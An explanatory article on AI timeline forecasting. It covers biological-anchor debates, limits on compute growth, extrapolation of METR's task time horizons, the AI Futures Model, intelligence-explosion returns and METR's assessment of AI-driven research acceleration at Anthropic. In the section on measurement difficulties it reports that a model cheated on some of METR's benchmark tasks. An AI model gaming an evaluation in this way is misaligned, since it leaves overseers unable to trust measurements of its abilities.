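In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, rejected the whole method of estimating AI's computing needs from the brain's. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one uses is a poor guide to the amount the other needs, and that an AI system's needs depend on methods nobody has discovered yet. He expected a new approach to replace current ones before the 2050s, and he did not think forecasters could represent it as a steady gain in efficiency.

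When he reasoned in Cotra's terms, he also arrived at an earlier date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he placed the right anchor between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which a capable mind learns as much as it can from limited experience. He expected new methods to make AI development less like evolution and more like childhood, and so to need less computation.

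Holden Karnofsky, who helped to lead Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticism targeted assumptions that Cotra had not made. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends the method as a way of setting limits. He argues that training one gigantic model is an unusually crude route to general AI. If it would work, the date when someone could afford it is a rough upper limit on when general AI will arrive, and a cleverer method would only bring general AI sooner.

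Cotra said in 2022 that the model's results had been close to her overall view in 2020, so readers who took 2050 as a central forecast were interpreting it much as she did. If 2050 is instead read as a limit, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to.

Later events have partly supported each side. No new approach of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has appeared, and Alexander thinks the steady growth Cotra measured has mostly continued. But Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect general AI before 2050 that did not depend on a new approach. He argued that either current methods would succeed quickly or researchers would have decades to find better ones, and Alexander considers that argument basically right.

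### A budget of 10⁴⁵ operations

In a thought experiment, Kokotajlo imagines that AI researchers can use 10⁴⁵ operations but have no better ideas than they have today. This is 10,000 times Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution, enough for very inefficient methods, including something like a simulation of natural selection. Anyone who thinks the researchers would almost certainly succeed in building general AI has accepted an upper limit on the computation it requires. The requirement must then lie between the largest training run so far and 10⁴⁵ operations, and the forecaster has to decide how to spread their probability over that range.

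As an illustration, suppose the computing power general AI needs is equally likely to fall within any of the 22 factors of ten between GPT-3's 10²³ and 10⁴⁵, which gives each a probability of about 4.5%. At the actual growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows by a little over ten factors of ten between 2020 and 2030, so the chance of general AI by 2030 is about 47%. At the 3.6-fold rate that Cotra's assumptions implied, it is about 25%. Both figures are far above her own estimate of 8% because she put little weight on the low end of the range.

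The argument's weakness is that the budget does not determine how to spread the probability. The 47% would rise to 86% if the forecaster thought 10³⁵ operations would be enough, and would fall close to zero if the forecaster thought nothing below 10³⁵ would work.

This way of thinking led Kokotajlo to expect general AI much sooner. He called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, but argued that her estimates of the computation needed were much too high and that the requirement might fall faster than she projected. He recalls changing each number in her spreadsheet at the time to the one he believed and getting a median of around 2030, compared with his early 2020 median of about 2050.

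A critic later asked Kokotajlo what use such a model is if it can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, and suggested that people start with an intuition and then find numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his own intuitions, though he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe. The AI Futures Project's current model still estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires, but it bases the estimate on the length of tasks that AI can complete instead of on biology.

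### Why growth may slow around 2030

Effective compute cannot grow tenfold a year forever. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, argues that computing power and research staff can both keep growing at current rates until at least 2028, but not much beyond 2030. If general AI has not arrived by about then, progress will slow and the chance of its arriving in any given year will fall. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* also predicted in 2025 that growth in computing power would start slowing in about four years.

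Part of the recent growth in AI computing power can happen only once. Production of AI chips has grown faster than chip production as a whole by taking factory capacity from mobile phone chips, and AI chips now use about half of the most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, they will use all of it, and growth will depend on how fast TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, can build factories. Those factories need machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. 80,000 Hours thinks that even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough machines for chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would then grow by a little over 50% a year, compared with a recent three- to fivefold increase each year.

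Electricity could become another limit. AI chips are on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would raise that share to 40% or more.

Research staff are the other input. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so a steady rate of progress requires an ever larger workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the field can repeat such growth only a few times before it runs out of talented people. Slower growth in computing power would also mean researchers could run fewer experiments. If computing power grew 1.5-fold a year and algorithms improved 1.7-fold, closing the illustrative 10,000-fold gap would take almost ten years instead of 3.7.

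Cotra made a similar argument in 2022, but she expected the spending boom to become hard to sustain much later, in the 2040s or 2050s. By then, she expected companies to be spending tens of billions of dollars on training models. Companies are already spending that much on the computing clusters for 2028.

Investment in 2026 shows no sign of the slowdown yet. 80,000 Hours estimates that the total computing power available for AI is growing about threefold a year. The leading AI companies' revenue is running at about $100 billion a year, so they can afford a $10 billion training run. Their revenue growth has sped up, from 3-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold in 2026 up to the end of September. The next hundredfold increase would take trillions of dollars, but at current growth rates revenue would reach that level in one to three years.

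These figures weaken the simplest version of the argument, that training will soon cost too much. If AI earned trillions, companies could also pay two or three times as much for electricity and fund many more chip factories, since TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years. AI that could do the work of researchers would remove the limit on staff, but experiments would still need chips. 80,000 Hours gives roughly a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and adds that these estimates can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. Investment in 2026 tests the chip production part of the argument least, because that limit would not take effect until about 2029.

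## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can finish

Cotra's estimate started from the brain, so nobody could check it against the performance of an actual AI system. Forecasters can now use METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. They try to predict when that length, called the time horizon, will be great enough for a company to do without its programmers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

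Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program 30 times faster at testing trading strategies takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

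METR timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI system then attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

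chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted for each system. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, or its 50% horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the fitted probability of success is 80%.

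In 2025 the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours might have an 80% horizon of 2 hours, and the same curve would give it a 20% chance of finishing a 50-hour task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler explanation, in which an AI has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. That would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, a smaller gap than METR found.

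Tasks of the same length also differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. It succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks of around that length, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Repeating a task does not make it longer. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a manager could share them out among a thousand people.

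### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizon had doubled at almost the same rate. If the trend continued, AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They noticed faster growth in 2024 and early 2025, which would bring that date forward to about 2027, but they had only seven leading models from those years.

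Many readers thought the result confirmed that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study revealed little about AGI beyond providing evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That evidence has since weakened because the faster pace continued.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated from a larger set of 228 tasks that AI time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this acceleration came from changing the tasks, since the old set had given doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same periods. GPT-5's horizon was 55% higher on the new set than on the old one.

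METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the new measurements: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

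| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

Two more doublings from 40 hours would bring the horizon to roughly a working month by the middle of 2027. The growth has also lasted longer than some expected. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Cotra noted on Planned Obsolescence that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, about half of what METR had measured by November.

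The recent values are much less certain than the older ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. In the January set, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

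Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend's slope than in any one model's horizon. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together, which leaves the doubling time almost unchanged. But forecasting a date requires the current horizon as well as the slope. If the horizon doubles every four months, starting from 5 hours rather than 66 delays the forecast date by about 15 months.

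### Turning a horizon into a date

The calculation itself is short:

time left = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The number of doublings needed to reach a target is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the current horizon. For example, going from an 80% horizon of 3 hours in April 2026 to one work-year, or 2,000 hours, is a 667-fold increase, or about 9.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, this would take 37.5 months, until about May 2029. At the original study's pace of seven months per doubling, it would take about five and a half years.

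Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last. If the first takes four months and each one after it is 10% shorter, n doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

Under this assumption, 9.4 doublings would take about 25 months, so AI would reach the target around May 2028. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months.

| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings from 3 hours | Time at a constant 4 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
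|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.8 | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| One work-year | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Three work-years | 11.0 | 3.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 125 work-years | 16.3 | 5.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Infinite | – | Never | 3.3 years |

The starting value matters less than the other two choices. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technologist Ramez Naam, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model that spring, at 4 hours. At a constant pace, starting from 4 hours would bring the one-year target forward by less than two months.

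### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

The forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 used this kind of extrapolation as one of its two methods. It put a large share of the probability on a curve where each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 titotal, a blogger with a background in computational physics, criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

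titotal objected that the authors had offered only weak arguments for the accelerating curve. They had also fixed the 10% figure, with no allowance for being wrong about it, and the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly when titotal ran it backward. Several very different curves could pass close to the few data points available, so the data could not show which was right.

If the curve is accelerating, the forecast also depends mostly on the assumed acceleration and little on what AI can do today. If the 80% horizon in April 2026 was really 18 minutes, a tenth of the assumed 3 hours, a constant four months per doubling would put the date for reaching a one-year horizon 13 months later. If each doubling is instead 10% shorter than the last, the date moves back by only about four months.

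Lifland replied that month and accepted some of the specific criticisms. The group corrected mistakes in the model and its description. He still thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible. He also disagreed with titotal's advice against basing major decisions on such models, since people who ignore them still have to plan around some guess about the future.

### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced that forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of extending it directly over calendar time. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder (AC) would need and how much easier each doubling is than the last, and the model calculates the effective compute required. It then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that level, given its chips, its staff and the help it gets from AI as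 it progresses.

In its December model, the AI Futures Project forecast full coding automation about three years later than in its earlier model, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before reaching that point. New evidence of slow progress contributed little to the delay.

The April 2026 version brought the date forward again. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They had switched to METR's January estimates and added three newer models, whose horizons continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC needed, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

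The formula gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. At 5.5 months per doubling, the horizon would take about 60 months to grow from 3 hours to three work-years. Shortening the doubling time to four months removes about 16 of those months, and lowering the target removes another six. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the two changes together remove about 13 months instead of 23. Kokotajlo's median for an AC actually moved by about a year and a half. In its April update, the AI Futures Project called the METR trend flawed but the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

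### No agreed horizon for an Automated Coder

In December 2025, Lifland set the task length required for an automated coder (AC) at 125 years, while Kokotajlo set it at three years, though they work on the same model and had access to the same measurements. If task length doubles every four months, that difference shifts the forecast by about 21 months. By August, Lifland and colleagues counted this among the method's "huge weaknesses" and doubted whether any finite task length corresponds to an AC.

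The case for an infinite horizon starts from the idea that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. No finite horizon describes such a system, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. In the comments on the December model, Kokotajlo defended this with a simple picture. An AI starts a task with a lead over a person, but the person improves the work faster and eventually overtakes it. The AI's horizon is the moment when that happens:

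horizon = AI's initial lead ÷ (person's rate of progress − AI's rate of progress)

If the AI leads by 10 units and the person gains on it by 1 unit an hour, the horizon is 10 hours. If the AI improves until the person gains only 0.1 units an hour, the horizon is 100 hours. Once the AI works as fast as the person, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite. A modest further improvement in the AI can therefore lengthen its horizon enormously.

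A reader with a background in physics disagreed, arguing that people's working lives limit how long any human task can be. A programmer might spend the equivalent of ten full years programming, so an AI that reliably handled ten-year tasks would already be superhuman, and reliably handling one-month tasks might be enough. The horizon could grow exponentially past both lengths and still be finite. The reader also doubted that AI makes steady progress on long problems, since extra computation tends to bring diminishing gains and may stop helping.

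Kokotajlo replied that curved lines lead to the same general conclusion as straight ones. He also accepted steady exponential growth towards a lower target as a reasonable view, and the model lets users choose it. As the table above shows, reaching one work-month at a constant pace takes less time than reaching one work-year at an accelerating pace.

METR's data cannot settle what will happen on much longer tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty generally rose linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, as METR's curve assumes, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

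Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth measured so far. They worry that beyond 30 hours there might be another range where longer tasks are barely harder, so the horizon would grow quickly with little gain in ability. There might instead be a range where difficulty rises steeply with length, so the horizon would stall while AI kept improving. In either case, a formula that counts every doubling as the same step would give the wrong date.

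### Tidy tasks and real work

Every task in METR's original set had to be scorable by a program. None involved other people or AI agents, and few punished a single mistake severely. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that these differences from ordinary work, together with a small and unrepresentative group of human testers, justify dismissing the benchmark almost entirely.

Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel or took place in a changing environment. AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but it improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is some evidence that the doubling time applies beyond the tidiest tasks, even if the horizon itself does not. The evidence is limited because all of these tasks still had automatic scoring.

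The human timings depend heavily on who does the task. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. AI performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times. METR therefore compares the horizon to the work of a new employee or freelancer, who has to learn the context first.

This helps explain why companies report much shorter horizons for their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Dividing a 40-hour horizon by 5 to 18 gives about 2 to 8 hours, so at the 50% level OpenAI's figures fit METR's fairly well. The agents also completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, a higher rate than in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at that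 rate had more than doubled in seven months.

The figures for reliable work are less favorable. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of around 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 41 times longer than Google's and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. Differences between contractors and insiders could explain much of that gap, but probably not all of it. Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the trend.

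A constant gap between the benchmark and real work would only delay the date. If the horizon on real work were always 33 times shorter, AI would need five more doublings, or 20 months at the April pace. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam argues, the benchmark's doubling time is the wrong one to use. A few months of data from one company are too little to show whether the gap is constant or growing, and growth was slower at an 80% success rate but fast at lower rates.

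METR's November update added tasks that need more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI to code by rewarding programs that pass a test, but they have no similar test for whether a research direction is good. Weak judgment is less of an obstacle to building an AC, which only has to replace programmers, than a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which also needs research taste.

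### Uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the group added two ways to estimate when an AC will arrive without choosing a time horizon. Its preferred one uses coding uplift, the number of times faster that software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method extrapolates uplift minus one:

time left = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

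Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of an AC in May 2028.

Engineers cannot easily tell how much faster AI makes them, and estimates of the current uplift varied widely. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 but thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, raising the uplift from 1.2 to 4 would move the arrival of an AC from the spring of 2029 to the autumn of 2027.

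The growth rate also relied heavily on Anthropic's surveys. The staff's estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo thought employees probably overestimated the benefit, but a constant exaggeration would not by itself produce such rapid growth. After correcting for an unusually strong model at the end of the period, the group got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt believed growth was slower.

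The full model treats coding as many tasks of varying difficulty. It uses the current uplift and its growth rate to estimate how quickly AI will take over the harder tasks, then finds the point at which a company would choose AI alone over people alone. In this model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the work. The group gave uplift the most weight because it thought the target was clearer than a time horizon and the result depended less on assumptions about acceleration.

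For the revenue method, the group related the annualized revenue of the leading AI company to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected that growth to slow, and their central estimate of the current rate was five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth a year, revenue takes about 15 months to increase tenfold. They then had to guess a company's revenue when it first built an AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

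Kokotajlo was more confident in August because these two methods and the time horizon method agreed. The model combines all three in a weighted mixture. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be, because the same person chose the inputs for all three and already had a forecast in mind. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his inputs.

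## Whether AI can speed up AI research

Extrapolating a trend assumes that its causes will keep working about as well as before. AI companies now delegate much of their research to AI, and if that makes AI improve faster, extrapolation gives dates that are too late. Erdil told Patel that he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly over how far this speedup can go without more chips.

### A loop on a fixed stock of chips

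Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a two-step loop. AI systems do research, which gives a company a larger and faster research staff than it could hire. That staff then improves the company's software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that go into AI, which makes the staff still larger and more able. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

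Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. By one estimate, once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one such company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

Diminishing returns work against the loop, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The number r describes this balance. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles.

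Suppose r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before (2 to the power of 1/1.2). But the previous doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who finish the larger job in 1.78 ÷ 2, or 0.89, of the time. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, and the doubled staff needs 1.35 times as long. In general:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^((1 − r)/r)

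Progress speeds up when r is above 1, holds steady when r is exactly 1 and fades when r is below 1.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes four months | Software improvement needed before progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 18 years | Never ten times faster |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.3 years | Never ten times faster |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 years | 1,000,000-fold |
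| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.1 years | 130-fold |

The formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's efforts, and some work is hard to divide. If twice the staff produced only 1.4 times the output, each doubling at r = 1.2 would take 0.94 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.89. Progress would accelerate more gradually, but it would still accelerate only if r were above 1.

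### How little anyone knows about r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

In the simple model above, with a first doubling of four months, reaching a tenfold pace takes 13 months if r is 1.9 and 33 months if r is 1.2. The year-and-a-half figure therefore depends a good deal on the value of r and the length of the first doubling.

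The estimates are weak. Chan and colleagues say the estimates rely on limited data and stylized assumptions and leave substantial uncertainty. The lower estimate is also close enough to the threshold that the loop would fade if the true value were a quarter smaller. The data come from human researchers with a growing stock of chips, but the forecast applies them to a far larger AI staff with a fixed stock.

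Erdil co-wrote a 2024 paper on the same quantity. According to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, that paper found that returns may be above the threshold, but the evidence was imperfect and varied from one area to another.

Even a correct estimate of r from past data would not show how long r will stay above 1. If r is 1.2, software has to become a million times more efficient before progress is ten times faster, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. If r is 1.9, a 130-fold improvement is enough, which is much more plausible.

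All of this describes research that AI does without people, which no company has achieved yet. Chan and colleagues think today's productivity gains fall short of what an intelligence explosion would require, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but doubts that this would run away to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

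Until AI can do all of AI research, the work left to people limits how much AI can speed it up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software, which lets the same chips do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the work and nothing can replace it. Even if they spend all their time on that tenth, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Going twenty times as fast requires cutting the human share to a twentieth. To do that, AI has to learn new kinds of work, so running more copies of the same AI would not be enough.

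### Experiments need chips too

AI systems that do research also have to test their ideas, and most AI experiments use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats running these systems, running their experiments and training the next model as separate uses of chips, any of which can become a bottleneck. If a company has a fixed number of chips, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments.

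How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. A large staff might design its tests more carefully, or run small ones where it would once have run large ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula:

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power for experiments, L is the research labor, and γ sets their relative weight. Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weight, and AI then multiplies the labor by 1,000 while the computing power stays the same. Research effort rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58, only doubles if σ is 0.5, and doesn't rise at all if σ is zero.

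Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give σ = 2.58, which means that labor and chips replace each other easily and an explosion is plausible.

They then tried a version that counts only experiments near the size of the leading models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, and σ came out at −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers would add nothing without more large experiments. An explosion would then require each improvement in software to make the next one easier to find, in which case human researchers could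 set one off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

So the same 27 data points, each covering one company in one year, support opposite conclusions. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research computing power only for OpenAI in 2024. It was a third of the amount used for training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this could make the result for large experiments badly wrong, because using a fixed ratio comes close to assuming that the number of such experiments never changed.

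The dispute is therefore mostly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can predict how a full-sized model will behave from tests a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. A fixed advantage of that kind doesn't alter Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion, but one that kept growing because AI became better at learning from small tests could loosen the limit. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. They want companies to release more data on the question.

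Training time may also be a limit. A large training run can take three months or more, and a thousand extra researchers would not reduce this wait unless they made training more efficient or found ways to keep improving an existing model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these estimates of the loop use data from before AI did much research. METR studied Anthropic, where AI now does much research. Its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic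 gave it free use of its models for the work.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks and said they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about two years' progress at the earlier rate in one year. Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its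 own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that they matter a lot because they rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate.

METR's figure of 1.9 depends on how it did the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the earlier rate is an unreliable baseline. Naam believes that much of Anthropic's acceleration on public measures came from catching up with its rivals.

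METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, "perhaps ≈80%", but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helped mostly as an assistant. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

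Anthropic's employees gave a much larger number. In interviews and informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing.

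Experiments have not produced a better estimate. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR's early 2025 trial found AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. They judged the data from a follow-up unreliable. The 2025 result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but it is a reason to be cautious about a reported twelvefold gain.

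METR also looked for the bottlenecks that worry Whitfill and Wu. It saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data, or computation for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is the best evidence yet against the compute objection, because it comes from inside a company that runs the experiments. However, it covers only a year, and Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed. METR said it was not confident in the assessment, which had changed several times with new information.

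Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and their agreement let the company remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR could say only what kind of evidence was missing, and it acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment more than is ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

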